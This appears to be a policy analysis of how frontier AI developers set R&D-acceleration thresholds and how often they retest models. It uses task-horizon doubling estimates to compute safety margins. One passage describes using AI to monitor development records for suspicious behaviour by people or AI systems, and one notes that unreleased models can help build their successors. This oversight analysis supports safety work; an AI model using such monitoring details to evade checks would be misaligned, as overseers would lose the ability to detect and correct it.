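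Acting on a forecast is faster than waiting for a measurement, but harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The filing also doesn't specify how much acceleration the company expects or when.

Anthropic's response is less definite than the threshold. The company plans to test alignment more thoroughly, record critical development work, and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry in its policy but does not commit to adopting them on its own. It remains free to pause development, and in November it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

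OpenAI's threshold has a firmer response but could take longer to confirm. Its framework gives four weeks per model generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If the required "several months" of evidence means three, OpenAI could produce about three new generations before the evidence was complete, progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 rate. The framework offers an earlier trigger as an alternative, a research agent better than any human scientist, but identifying one also requires a test.

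### How often to retest

Safety tests of a model's abilities go out of date as new models appear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that task horizons double about every 3.6 months. A task horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the trend holds, a margin below a threshold lasts

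3.6 × log₂(margin) months

A twofold margin therefore lasts 3.6 months and a fourfold margin lasts 7.2 months. With a test every three months, a twofold margin leaves about 18 days to respond. With a test every six months, a twofold margin is too small, because models could cross the threshold more than two months before the next test. A fourfold margin would leave five weeks to respond at that six-month interval.

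Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months. In 2024, the company finished one round three days late and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, called for a risk report every three to six months, and the first two came out in February and August. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for tests when there are new models or major changes, not at fixed intervals. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing after every three months of fine-tuning progress or a sixfold increase in effective computing power, while later versions call only for regular tests.

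A fixed interval becomes less protective as progress speeds up. In March 2025, METR estimated that task horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

| Time between tests | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10.1 times |

At the November 2026 rate, six months allows as much growth as nearly a year did at the older rate. To limit growth between tests to the same factor of 1.8, a company would have to test about every three months, the interval that Anthropic gave up.

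The margin also has to cover the time needed to run the tests and respond. Suppose a company tests every six months, takes one month to finish the tests and needs two more to improve its safeguards. The margin must last nine months, so it has to be at least 5.7-fold. The best public models had reached a task horizon of up to 27 hours by November 2026. If the company's threshold were 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, its margin would be 5.9-fold and last 9.2 months, about a week longer than required.

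Waiting for an outside review would use up much more of the margin. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report in May and its review of the August report in November. If such a review added 2.7 months, the company in the example would need a margin of about 9.5-fold.

### Limits of the retesting arithmetic

If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the last, and a larger margin would then add less protection when a company most needs it. If every doubling took 20% less time than the one before, a fourfold margin would last 6.5 months instead of 7.2, and an eightfold margin 8.8 months instead of 10.8.

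The current task horizon is less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error could eliminate a twofold margin and leave a fourfold margin lasting less than three months. It would matter less if the company had set its threshold from an earlier model's score on the same tasks, because the error would affect both the threshold and the current horizon.

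Equal multiples of task length are not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Task difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with each doubling outside that range. Today's horizons are well above 30 minutes, so treating each doubling as equally hard is more defensible now than it was for early models.

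The largest uncertainty is whether success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals 18 months of progress. A company whose threshold concerned real research work might therefore have much more time than it would estimate from benchmark scores. Relying on that extra time would be risky for dangers that need only a well-defined task, such as finding a software flaw.

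The tests also stop working when models solve nearly all the tasks. Anthropic once used as a checkpoint tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but a test with no task longer than eight hours cannot measure a 27-hour horizon. By the time of its August report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had reached their limit, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A retesting plan therefore needs dates for replacing the tasks as well as for running them.

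A company could replace the fixed interval with one that depends on growth. For example, it could run a small automatic test every week and start a full evaluation whenever the estimated horizon has grown 1.8-fold since the last full evaluation. It should also test unreleased models from the day staff start using them, because a model can help build its successor before either is released.
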